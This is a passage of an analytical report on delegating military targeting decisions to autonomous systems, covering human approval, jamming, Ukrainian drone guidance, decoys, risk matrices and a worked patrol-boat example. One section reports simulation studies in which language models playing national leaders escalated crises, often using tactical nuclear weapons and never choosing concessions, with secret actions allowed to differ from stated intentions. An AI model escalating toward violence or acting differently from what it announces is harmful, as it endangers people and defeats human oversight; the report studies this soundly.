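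The study also lists automation bias and confusion about which mode a system is in under this dimension. A planner who skipped the dimension because it is not meant for lethal weapons would miss both issues, although the teaming dimension includes the question of whether a system can detect a complacent user.

### What makes approval more than a formality

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
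| The reviewer can check separate evidence | A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs encourage independent verification | Fairly good, though not specific to combat |
| The reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer | Participants in both aircraft experiments did so, and the cadets caught most wrong advice | Indirect, as neither experiment tried the reverse order |
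| There is enough time | Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in harder rounds | Weak, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft |
| The reviewer knows how well the system was tested | Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was "extensively" tested | Mixed |
| Refusing or waiting is a real option | Action bias, and the difficulty of leaving a short list of options | Mostly argument |

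The experiment's design leaves the fourth condition with only mixed support. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the label as well-judged trust. But the advice was equally likely to be right under either label, so the cadets gave extra weight to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy. Officers who respond to test results in this way need results that hold where they are fighting.

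Explanations are often added to this list, but the evidence for them is weaker. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A picture of the queue outside the warehouse would help the officer more than a paragraph on why the software chose the building.

A force also has to find out whether its reviewers are evaluating recommendations before approving them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which no recommendation that could affect weapons takes effect without human approval. The proposal calls for measuring how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Nobody has built the system yet. The override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers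 who reject 2% of recommendations may have excellent software or may be approving them with little scrutiny.

A force can test how well reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting errors in an exercise. If instructors hide 25 wrong targets among 500 and the reviewers reject ten targets, all of them planted errors, the override rate is 2%. The reviewers caught 40% of the errors and would have approved attacks on the other 15 wrong targets. The force can then give reviewers more time, fewer targets or a better display, and see whether they miss fewer errors.

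Checking recommendations is harder after real attacks, because the evidence may come from the same system. Annett and Giordano warn of a loop in which the same data are used to support a decision and to judge its result, so a strike looks successful because it matches the model. Someone with a separate source, such as a patrol or a local hospital, has to check at least a sample of the results.

If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors, the commander should plan as if the software selected the targets by itself. The recommendations would then need the same limits on time, area and type of target as an autonomous weapon, even though a human approves them.

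## Enemy speed, jamming and deception

In war, the enemy influences which errors reviewers face and how long they have to find them, both of which instructors decide in an exercise. The enemy can also cut the radio link between the reviewers and the weapon. Even if a commander wants a person to make a decision, there may be no one who can make it in time.

### Seconds to defend a ship

Navies began letting machines make this kind of decision decades ago. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. The Navy tested it at sea in 1977, and production started a year later, according to the Pentagon's GulfLINK website. The gun can find, evaluate and track a target, fire at it and check the result without an operator's help. Letting it do so is fairly uncontroversial because it mostly destroys missiles and the crew it protects can supervise it.

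NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says that an early version of the system, in automatic mode, ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and fires at about 3,600 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, would reach the ship in 30 seconds from the first distance and 12 seconds from the second. At three times that speed, it would take 10 seconds and 4 seconds. The operator who needed 45 seconds to stop a faulty drone would be too slow to approve firing at either missile.

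People still decide whether to fire at many threats farther away. In 2023 and 2024, US destroyers in the Red Sea defended shipping against missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The captain of the USS Mason said his crew could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to choose a response (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The captain of the USS Carney said his crew had "nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, the crew had to make sure that the missile was coming towards them and within range, and that nobody was on deck.

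A few seconds can therefore be enough for a human decision if the question is narrow and the crew has practised it. But at 9 seconds per decision, a captain can deal with only six missiles in a minute. If ten arrive together, the captain can approve firing at the whole group, but then software has to decide which missile to engage first.

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of another destroyer, the USS Gravely, and was seconds from impact when the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). A defence official would not explain why the crew used the Phalanx instead of a longer-range weapon (Military Times, 2024), so it is unclear whether a slow human decision contributed.

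An automatic weapon doesn't help if people switch it on too late. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired at the frigate USS Stark, and the first missile took about two minutes to arrive. A lookout mistook the launch for a distant object on the water. With a minute left, an officer gave permission to put the Phalanx, the ship's automatic gun, on standby, and the missile hit the ship, according to the naval history site Station HYPO. The key human decision was when to activate the gun. Activating it earlier would have protected the Stark better, but near an air route it would have put airliners at greater risk.

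Bases on land have the same problem. The US Army placed a land-based Phalanx at a base in Iraq in May 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. The wider system also warned people to take cover, and a Pentagon assessment, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, found it very effective at reducing casualties.

Faster software can also give people more time to decide. In a September 2026 test at a disused Dutch airbase, software from the company Intelic combined data from radars, cameras and a reconnaissance drone to identify a mock attacker, and a person launched the interceptor. Intelic's chief executive, whose company sells the software, said the process could be fully autonomous and that commanders sometimes have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a jet-propelled drone. But Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026)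 also reports that Ukrainian forces sometimes still pass on decisions by phone or chat app, and that automating communication saves minutes. A force that saves two minutes this way can use 20 seconds of that time for human approval.

### When the enemy cuts the link

A drone that loses contact can return to base, wait for the link to come back or continue alone. If a broken antenna caused the loss, returning is usually the safest choice. If an enemy is jamming the link, waiting helps little while the jamming lasts, and returning gives the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer can turn back every drone that comes near it.

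One of the CNA questions is whether the system is barred from areas where its control link could degrade. Such a ban is sensible for a patrol boat in peacetime, but it would ground most radio-controlled drones on a heavily jammed front. Commanders there have a strong reason to let drones continue without the link, and the risk depends on what the operator decided before it failed.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

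Many Ukrainian drones take over only at the end of the flight. A typical attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the target area and watches its video.
2. The operator finds a vehicle, judges that it is a military target and decides to attack it.
3. Software locks on to the vehicle and steers the drone for the last several hundred metres, even if the link fails.

Litnarovych (2026) describes this final phase. Ukrainian officials say that some drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

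The operator therefore decides on search, identification, selection and timing, and the drone takes over tracking and terminal guidance. But if the link fails, nobody can break off the attack, so the drone also takes over part of the engagement decision. At an assumed 20 metres a second, it covers the last 400 metres in 20 seconds. A civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time, but the operator's judgement is still recent.

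The Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, may take over more decisions from humans than a short-range drone does. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, says its tracking system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says drones of this kind home in on targets semi-autonomously. If an operator first picks a lorry as the target, the Hornet makes much the same decisions as a short-range drone. If it searches a road by itself, it also selects the target, and does so far behind the front, where a lorry is more likely to be civilian.

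The table lists figures on hit rates and scale. The Breaking Defense (2025) figures are estimates by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, and the count of intercepted drones comes from a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit with AI guidance, compared with remote control | 3 to 4 times as high | 2025 | Breaking Defense |
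| Share of purchased drones with AI guidance | 0.5%, with at least 50% wanted | Target for 2025 | Breaking Defense |
| Hornets used, most with AI guidance | More than 10,000 | Three months to September 2026 | Janes, from an unnamed defence source |
| Strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles | 130 | May 2026 | RSIS, from analysts' assessments |
| AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones | Dozens | November 2025 to June 2026 | JL |

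Dividing the 130 strikes by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the figures cover different periods and the 130 includes only strikes on one kind of target. The higher chance of a hit is also not evidence that the operator chose the right target. If operators misidentify one target in twenty, guidance that triples the hits also triples the number of wrong objects hit per hundred drones.

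Users disagree about how well AI targeting software works. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground, according to Euromaidan Press. He may have been describing an earlier version, since the newsletter Trench Art reports that short-range drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing drones in 2026. The pilot expected more drones to use fibre-optic cable, which limits where they can fly but lets the operator keep control to the end of the flight because an enemy cannot jam it.

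The drones come from many suppliers. Perennial Autonomy makes the Hornet, a US-developed weapon of a type that costs thousands of dollars. By 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million small first-person-view drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. European companies supply many other types. One brigade may use several types with different controls, so a commander can't assume that jamming will affect all of a unit's drones in the same way.

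### Errors that an enemy can choose

An enemy who cannot stop a drone may still be able to deceive it. Average error rates are a poor guide to this risk. Suppose that a classifier misidentifies 1% of ordinary objects and 40% of one type of decoy. If *d* is the share of objects that are this decoy, the overall error rate is:

0.01(1 − *d*) + 0.40*d*

| Share of objects that are the decoy | Overall error rate |
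|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 36.1% |

The second row could describe a test range and the fourth a battlefield a month later, with the same software. When the share of civilians rises, a larger share of the system's flags are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. An enemy with decoys can also raise the overall error rate.

Testers should therefore report the error rate for each type of object and highlight the highest. That rate may still be too low, because it covers only the tricks that testers thought of. Even 3,000 trials without an error don't show how well a system handles decoys if none of the trials included one.

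Attacking a decoy wastes a munition and, if the decoy is beside a house, can kill a family. If the enemy makes real weapons look harmless, the system will hold fire more often, and commanders may be tempted to lower the confidence level it requires before attacking. Lowering it would put more civilians at risk.

Drones with the same software make the same mistakes. People fall for decoys too, but two pilots may judge the same object differently and warn each other.

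### Why test results expire

An enemy can watch what a system attacks, keep the tricks that work and drop the rest, so tests done before it began learning measure performance against an easier opponent. Methods can change within months. Ukraine first fought Shahed drones with machine guns, jamming and missiles, began using piloted interceptors in August 2025, and was making AI-assisted strikes from November. Judgments about technology also become outdated. According to Trench Art, Jajcay, a former member of Ukraine's drone campaign, had good reason to see jamming as an existential problem, but AI guidance largely solved it in the months after he left.

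A test report for an autonomous system should name the enemy equipment and tactics it covers, and testers should repeat the relevant trials when those change. Retesting on a fixed schedule alone is a weak safeguard, because a new decoy could make a two-week-old result useless, while a result for a quiet sea might hold for years.

Predictable behaviour is easier for an enemy to learn. The Carney's captain said some Houthi weapons were "predictable enough" for his crew to use the ship's five-inch gun against them, which helped save missiles. An enemy could similarly exploit a drone that always approaches from the same direction or always turns back when jammed.

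CNA asks whether an autonomous system's decisions can confuse the enemy by being less predictable than a human's. But the system's commander also has to predict what it will do. The best compromise is probably to vary its routes and timing while keeping the limits on targets, area and force fixed. An enemy who learns those limits may still exploit them, for instance by hiding weapons near protected buildings, but any force that obeys the law faces this problem, whatever weapons it uses.

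### Whether a rival's autonomy leaves a choice

Supporters of autonomy argue that a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that does not. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard writes that commanders will need autonomous systems to survive and win, because machines can keep up pressure without tiring and one person can direct many of them. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine also cites speed. One question on the CNA list is whether keeping a decision with people would leave the enemy with a faster "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

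This argument is strongest when the enemy determines how much time there is to respond, as with a missile already in flight. A force that plans to strike a depot can often spend ten more minutes checking the target. In Ukraine, much of the case for autonomous guidance against ground targets comes from jamming. Jamming is a reason to automate the end of the flight, but not the choice of target. Gagnard's own example of a broad order, to find and destroy targets in a defined area, is based on the assumption that no civilians are present.

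The main objection is that when both sides speed up, both lose the time they need to correct mistakes. The CNA list covers whether a force's own systems, or the enemy's, could make events move too fast for a commander to understand.

Two uncrewed boats from rival navies could start fighting without either government deciding to, if each boat is programmed to answer a hostile act with a slightly stronger one. A faulty sensor on the first boat might register an attack, causing the boat to jam the second. The second would then fire a warning shot, and the exchange would continue. If each response takes two seconds, the boats would make about 22 responses in the 45 seconds an operator needs to intervene.

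### Evidence from simulated crises

In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues studied escalation by having five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, play national leaders. Each model controlled eight simulated nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and that the researchers found no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare, though it occurred with most of the models.

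Newer models also escalated in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for concession.

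Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one. The games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the deadline.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. A malfunction is more dangerous when a side has already escalated close to all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

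These results are weak evidence about weapons that react in seconds. The models played leaders, and the deadlines were counted in turns, so the models didn't have to compute quickly. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but that study used older models.

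The simulations and the boat example suggest treating defence and retaliation differently. A machine that shoots down an incoming missile protects its side without hitting the enemy's territory, but if it also strikes the launch site, it may turn a false alarm into a war. Leaving the decision to strike back to people keeps most of the protection that fast defence provides, although the enemy may have time to move the launcher.

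A rival might exploit this restraint. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably held back, and opponents learned to escalate against it. But a country that leaves retaliation to people can still retaliate, and a rival that knows a strike may follow an hour later has a reason not to attack.

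## How commanders weigh the risks in planning

A commander who wants to leave retaliation to people, or to let a drone finish an attack after its link fails, must decide this before the operation and write it into the orders. By then the staff may have separate estimates of how often the system errs, how many civilians are nearby, how fast an operator can step in and what the enemy might do. Someone has to combine these estimates to decide whether to use the system and within what limits.

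### Working through the questions

Stumborg and colleagues compare their list to the checklist that a pilot goes through before take-off, but 565 questions are too many for any one operation. They suggest the following procedure:

1. The commander's legal adviser picks the relevant questions with the help of technical and operational specialists on the staff. Questions about privacy, for example, drop out for a battlefield weapon.
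2. The staff answers them. A "no" usually marks a risk, but for some questions "yes" is the bad answer, such as whether using the system would deprive the commander of human creativity.
3. The adviser judges whether the force can realistically reduce each risk, and reports to the commander.
4. The commander reduces the risk, accepts it or leaves the system unused.

Leaving the system unused can create risks of its own, since a harbour without an uncrewed patrol boat may have no patrol at all.

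The answers to questions about risk depend on the situation as well as the system. One question is whether the system, such as an autonomous boat, can report malfunctions to its operator. The answer is "yes" if the commander is certain that enemy action, weather or a tired operator cannot interrupt communications, and there is then no risk to reduce on this point. The answer changes to "no" if the boat moves to a strait where the enemy has jammers. Staff must therefore answer the questions again for each operation.

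Military staffs plan years ahead for operations that may never happen. Stumborg and colleagues would like the rules of engagement to cover most of the risks at that early stage, when there is still time to change equipment or training.

Staff can use the checklist at several steps of the US joint planning process. During mission analysis, they can list the available systems and the legal limits on them. When they develop and compare courses of action, they can include one that uses no autonomous systems. In the war game that tests each course of action, an officer who plays the enemy can jam the link and see which checklist answers change from "yes" to "no". The commander accepts the remaining risks when approving a course of action, and the final order sets limits on area, time and targets.

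However, a list of "no" answers gives a one-sided picture. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy does not always increase risk, but they omit the cases where it doesn't, because those need no new safeguards. A commander who counted only problems would rarely use an autonomous system, even one that made fewer mistakes than people.

### Risks that developers pass on

Some of the risks a commander has to weigh remain because the developer ran out of money. Under the study's proposal, a programme manager would go through the same list of risks years earlier, discard those that don't apply and divide the rest into threshold and objective requirements. The system must meet the threshold requirements. If the programme cannot afford one, it has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept more risk, or stop. Objective requirements are desirable, and the programme meets them if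 it can.

Suppose that a jam-resistant radio for a patrol boat is only an objective requirement, meaning it is desired but not mandatory, and the programme drops it to save money. The developers have accepted the risk that the boat will break down without anyone knowing, but the commander who receives the boat bears that risk. Stumborg and colleagues write that programme managers accept such risks "tacitly". A commander needs them in writing, because staff who do not know about the cheaper radio may answer "yes" when asked whether they would know if the boat malfunctioned.

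Developers and their superiors can also refuse a risk altogether. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study of how forces should use autonomous weapons, describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition. The US Air Force and Army developed this small flying weapon to search an area for targets by itself. Its tests were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew a longer mission.

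### Who may accept a risk

US forces commonly rate a risk by its probability and its severity. The Army's risk management manual, ATP 5-19, has five levels of probability, from "unlikely" to "frequent", and four of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Each combination is rated as a low, medium, high or extremely high risk. A death counts as catastrophic, and a catastrophic event is a medium risk even when it is unlikely. An armed system that could kill a bystander is therefore always at least a medium risk, however many safeguards the force adds.

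The rating determines who may accept the residual risk left after mitigation. The table shows who usually has this authority for system development under the Pentagon's system-safety rules and for Army operations. Higher headquarters can keep more of these decisions for themselves.

| Remaining risk | Developing a system | Army operation |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest | "High": the service's acquisition executive | "Extremely high": a general |
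| Second | "Serious": a programme executive officer | "High": a brigade commander |
| Third | "Medium": the programme manager | "Medium": a battalion commander |
| Least | "Low": the programme manager | "Low": a company commander |

Developers use "high" for the greatest level of risk, while Army commanders use it for the second greatest. A brigade commander who reads "high" in a developer's report might wrongly assume that a colonel is allowed to accept the risk. Asking whether everyone uses the same risk management framework, which is one of CNA's questions on shared terminology, would reveal this difference.

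Moving the decision up the ranks also has drawbacks. A general can see the political consequences of a mistake better than a captain, but knows less about the particular bay or street and takes longer to reach. Deveraux warns that allowing only the most senior leaders to release autonomous weapons would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. He proposes varying the authority by theatre and type of weapon instead. A joint task force or division could control the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.

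### What a risk matrix hides

A table that combines probability and severity is called a risk matrix. Blanchard and colleagues give an illustrative one for autonomous weapons:

| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
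| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The boxes are so coarse that a 1% and a 19% chance of major harm both count as low, while a 21% chance counts as high. Serious harm with a probability of up to 20% counts as negligible, but few commanders would accept that if the harm were an attack on a bus.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose major harm counts as 100 points and moderate harm as 10. A 19% chance of major harm then has an expected harm of 0.19 × 100 = 19 points, while a 41% chance of moderate harm has an expected harm of 0.41 × 10 = 4.1 points. The matrix rates the first risk low and the second high, so a staff that followed it would focus on the smaller risk.

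The risk rating also depends on the period it covers. A weapon that fails in 1% of engagements has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 engagements. If a failure would do major harm, the risk is low for one engagement but high for the whole campaign. An officer who wants to use the weapon could rate each engagement separately and so avoid having to ask a superior for approval.

Blanchard and colleagues worry most about subjective ratings, because two organisations may rate the same weapon differently. They discuss several remedies from other researchers. One is to replace the boxes with continuous scales and draw a band around each estimate to show its uncertainty. Another is to rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak. A probability below 20% based on weak knowledge could then be treated the same as one between 20% and 40% based on strong knowledge.

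The second remedy is more useful to a commander because it takes seconds and exposes the weakest part of most estimates. A low failure rate in 30 trials on a sunny range provides only weak knowledge of how often the system would fail in a foggy harbour. The adjustment still requires judgement, and two officers could disagree about what counts as "weak".

A risk matrix rates the danger of using a machine but leaves out the danger of not using it. For deciding whether to transfer a decision to a machine, this is a more basic problem than the matrix's crudeness. When the question is who must approve a risk, defenders of matrices can fairly argue that a crude tool every staff understands is better than a precise one nobody has time to use.

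### Whether autonomy is necessary

CNA's dimension on the necessity of autonomy mainly concerns whether the system offers enough military advantage over a non-autonomous alternative to justify the extra risk. Fewer civilian casualties count as an advantage. If both options perform about equally well, Stumborg and colleagues suggest that the commander may prefer the non-autonomous one, unless it carries the same legal and ethical risks.

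Commanders should compare an autonomous system with the best available alternative. A drone that searches for mines has a clear advantage over a diver, but less of one over a remotely operated vehicle that already does the job. The study's 43 questions on necessity cover the classic reasons for using a machine (dull, dirty or dangerous work) and others such as longer range, better sensors and too much information for people to handle. One question is whether a force's existing structure and staffing make the system necessary. A shortage of people is a real reason, but a force that caused the shortage by cutting posts would be using those cuts to justify the system.

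Another question is whether the machine's speed justifies the risk of mistakes that a human would be unlikely to make. This can be put as a formula. If the machine decides, the expected cost of each decision is its error rate times the harm of an error. If a human decides, it is the human error rate times the same harm, plus the cost of the delay. Transferring the decision is therefore better if:

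(machine error rate − human error rate) × harm of an error < cost of human delay

Suppose that the machine is wrong 3% of the time and the human 1%, and that an error does 100 units of harm. Giving the decision to the machine then adds an average of (0.03 − 0.01) × 100 = 2 units of harm from errors. The human should keep the decision if waiting for their judgment does less harm than that, perhaps 0.5 units when a staff is checking a target that will still be there tomorrow. The machine should make it if the delay would do more harm, perhaps 20 units when a missile is on its way to a ship.

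### What the formula leaves out

If the law reserves a decision for humans, the result of the calculation is irrelevant. The formula also does not account for moral objections to machines killing people. If the machine makes fewer errors than the human, the left side is negative, and the formula assigns the decision to the machine even when waiting for a person would do no harm. Someone who objects to such killing on grounds of dignity would reject that conclusion even if the error rates were accurate.

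Commanders rarely know those rates, and the human rate is often even less certain than the machine's. After 30 trials without a failure, a machine could still be wrong up to 10% of the time. At 10%, the left side is (0.10 − 0.01) × 100 = 9, so a cautious commander would transfer the decision only if the harm from delay exceeded 9.

The formula also ignores whether errors happen together. If 50 boats each have a 3% chance of making the same mistake, the expected number of mistakes is 1.5, whether the boats fail independently or because of a shared flaw. But with a shared flaw, there is a 3% chance that all 50 boats make the mistake, which could sink a fishing fleet in one night.

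A formula that compares the harm from errors with the harm from delay must average both over the same decisions. Most objects a system detects are not attacking anyone, so the average harm from an error should not be compared with the harm from delay during an attack. If delay causes 200 units of harm when an object is attacking and none otherwise, and one object in 200 is attacking, the average harm from delay is 1 unit per object.

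The harm may also fall on different people, with fishermen suffering from the machine's errors and sailors from the human's delays. A commander who adds the two together is deciding how much risk to move from one group to the other, and the law does not allow the commander to value the fishermen at whatever figure gives the desired result.

The formula compares only two options, leaving a decision with a human or transferring it to a machine, but a machine can also recommend an action for a human to approve. A commander can also reduce the harm a delay would cause, for instance by putting more guards on a ship, which makes transferring decisions less urgent.

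### An armed boat in an anchorage

Suppose three supply ships are anchored in a bay from six in the evening until six in the morning. According to intelligence reports, the enemy may send uncrewed boats packed with explosives and will probably jam radio links. About 200 fishing boats pass through the bay in a night. The commander has an operator on shore and an uncrewed patrol boat with radar, cameras, a searchlight, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. The supply ships have armed guards on board.

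The necessity test gives different results for different functions. Suppose a commander has to guard a bay overnight and has no floating barrier, which would be a non-autonomous alternative. There are good reasons to use an autonomous boat to keep watch, because watching a dark bay for twelve hours is dull work and a crewed boat that intercepted an attacker might blow up with it. The case for letting the autonomous boat fire is much weaker, because the bay is full of fishermen.

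The formula shows by how much. Suppose that firing at a fishing boat does 100 units of harm, the error rates are again 3% and 1%, and one of the roughly 200 contacts is an attacker. The left side is still 2.

| Situation | Cost of delay if there is an attack | Average over 200 contacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works | 100 | 0.5 | Operator decides |
| The enemy jams the link, and there are no guards | 4,000 | 20 | Boat decides |
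| The enemy jams the link, and guards can fire | 200 | 1 | Guards decide |

The guards change the result because they need no radio link to see an attacker and shoot at it. But the result in the last row could easily change. An enemy who jams the link is probably doing so to attack, and if more than one contact in a hundred during the jamming is an attacker, the average cost of delay rises above 2 and, under the formula, the decision should go to the boat. The commander might still keep the decision with the guards, because the boat's 3% figure comes from tests without fishing traffic, and send out a crewed patrol boat as soon as jamming starts.

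The commander closes the water within 1,000 metres of the ships and tells the fishing harbour and passing vessels. The order then divides the work as follows.

| Targeting phase | Who decides | Bounds | What returns the decision to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Boat | Within 3 km of the ships, until 6 a.m. | A sensor fails, or the boat leaves its area |
| Detection | Boat | Reports every object above a set size | There are more contacts than it can follow |
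| Tracking | Boat | Marks a track as lost after 30 seconds without a signal | Two tracks merge |
| Identification | Boat suggests, operator decides | May suggest "fishing boat" or "unknown", never "hostile" | Any "unknown" contact comes within 2 km |
| Cueing | Boat | May direct cameras, searchlight and loudspeaker, but not the gun | A contact ignores two warnings |
| Prioritisation | Boat | Ranks contacts by the time they need to reach a ship | Two contacts are less than 30 seconds apart |
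| Selection | Operator | One contact at a time, inside the closed water | Never leaves the operator, but passes to the guards under jamming |
| Engagement timing | Operator | Permission to fire lapses after 15 seconds | Time runs out, or the contact turns away |
| Terminal guidance | Boat | Aims only at the selected contact | Another vessel comes near the line of fire |
| Engagement | Operator, though the boat may break off | Short bursts | The link fails, which locks the gun at once |
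| Damage assessment | Operator | No second attack without new permission | Always with the operator, who also looks for survivors |

An attacker travelling at 20 metres a second reaches the ships 100 seconds after crossing the 2 km line and 50 seconds after entering the closed water. The operator can use the first 50 seconds to look at the camera picture and listen for an answer to the warnings. If each decision to fire then takes 15 seconds, the operator can deal with three attackers that arrive together, but not four. The guards have to cover that case, and the commander should state this in the order.

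When the boat loses its link to the operator, it locks its gun, fires a flare to alert the guards and moves to a fixed position outside their line of fire. It keeps watching and recording. It is not allowed to finish an attack that the operator has already approved, because even 15 seconds is long enough for a fishing boat to get in the way. Once the link returns, the operator checks that the boat is responding to commands again before unlocking the gun.

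The order also needs a time for a new decision. If most of the fishing boats leave harbour at four in the morning, the previous evening's estimates are least reliable at that time. The commander could check the traffic and the jamming at half past three and decide whether to keep the gun available for the last two hours.

Even after all this, the guards might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, several attackers might arrive during jamming, or the patrol boat might run someone down in the dark. Because people could die, the remaining risk is at least medium on the Army's scale, so a company commander could not normally accept it alone. If the ships had no guards, the best solution might be to close the bay to fishing for one night or move the ships, instead of letting the patrol boat fire by itself.

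### Judging the planning or the function

Under Deveraux's framework, the boat might get more freedom. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design a weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it. Debate about the last seconds before a strike therefore misses most of the human role. He wants the Pentagon to define what a commander must do before activating an autonomous weapon, under four headings:

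- **Certification:** operators and planners pass a course and a simulated test, and one organisation is responsible for doctrine and training.
- **Authority:** policy states which level of command may release which weapon.
- **Restrictions:** the staff completes a checklist on routes, areas, time without human contact, types of target and the tactical reasons for using the weapon.
- **Accountability:** units investigate when a weapon attacks the wrong target, and share what they learn, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

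If a trained and certified staff plans a legal attack in this way, Deveraux would count the planning as the "appropriate" human judgement that US policy requires. This standard is much clearer than the current directive, which uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. It also suits weapons that nobody can contact after launch. But a staff can follow every step and still wrongly expect a bay to be empty when it fills with fishing boats at four in the morning. If planning counts as sufficient judgement, the commander has little reason to arrange another check.

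Deveraux allows for restrictions that would help here, such as policies forbidding attacks on people or on vehicles that are easily mistaken for civilian ones. He prefers to leave most such limits to the commander, because broad bans would make the weapons less useful. He also argues that a force needs less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning its position than in a planned attack where civilians may be present. In the formula's terms, delay has become more harmful. The commander still has a legal duty to tell fighters from civilians in an emergency, but may have less time and information to do so.

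In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) point out that a system with some autonomous functions is not autonomous as a whole. They propose setting the autonomy of each function according to the phase of the mission, its complexity and the ethical stakes. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data could have more freedom, while choosing and attacking a target would need immediate human evaluation and approval. The order for the patrol boat divides functions in much the same way.

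Annett and Giordano acknowledge that human approval takes time, but argue that the delay allows for better judgement, since only people can assess proportionality. This argument fits the operator in the bay, who has 50 seconds to look at a camera picture, but not a ship's crew with 4 seconds before a missile arrives, which is too little time to improve judgement. They also want operators to be able to intervene immediately at all times, which nobody can guarantee under jamming. Their model needs a rule for what happens when no human can intervene, and for most weapons near civilians the rule should be to stop attacking.

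### Asking how much risk a community accepts

Blanchard and colleagues write for regulators who decide which weapons to allow, so their framework is slower and broader. They adapt a method from climate research that breaks a risk into four parts. In the bay, the hazard would be the boat with its gun and software, the exposure would be the fishermen within range, their vulnerability might be that they have no radio to hear a warning, and the response would include the closed water and the lock on the gun.

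Because these parts can affect one another, a staff could use them to look for connections that aren't in CNA's checklist, such as several risks that all come from one jammed communications link.

The second half of their method is about how much risk a community is willing to take. For this they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (interference with a principle × its general importance) / (benefit of the weapon × general importance of that benefit)

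If the two general weights are equal, the result is the rating for a weapon's interference with the protection of civilians divided by the rating for its military benefit. Ratings of 4 and 2 give a result of 2, so protecting civilians should prevail. Ratings of 2 and 4 give 0.5, which leaves more room for the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers of their own because there is no consensus on them and they could seem arbitrary.

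Unlike the formula for delay, this makes the value judgement visible. But it could wrongly suggest that every principle is open to trade. Proportionality does involve a trade, but no military benefit can outweigh the ban on directing an attack at civilians. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of states, armed forces and humanitarian organisations to settle how much risk is tolerable, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs in it. A commander in a bay can't wait for that forum, but could work within limits it had already set.

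### Counting delay as a risk

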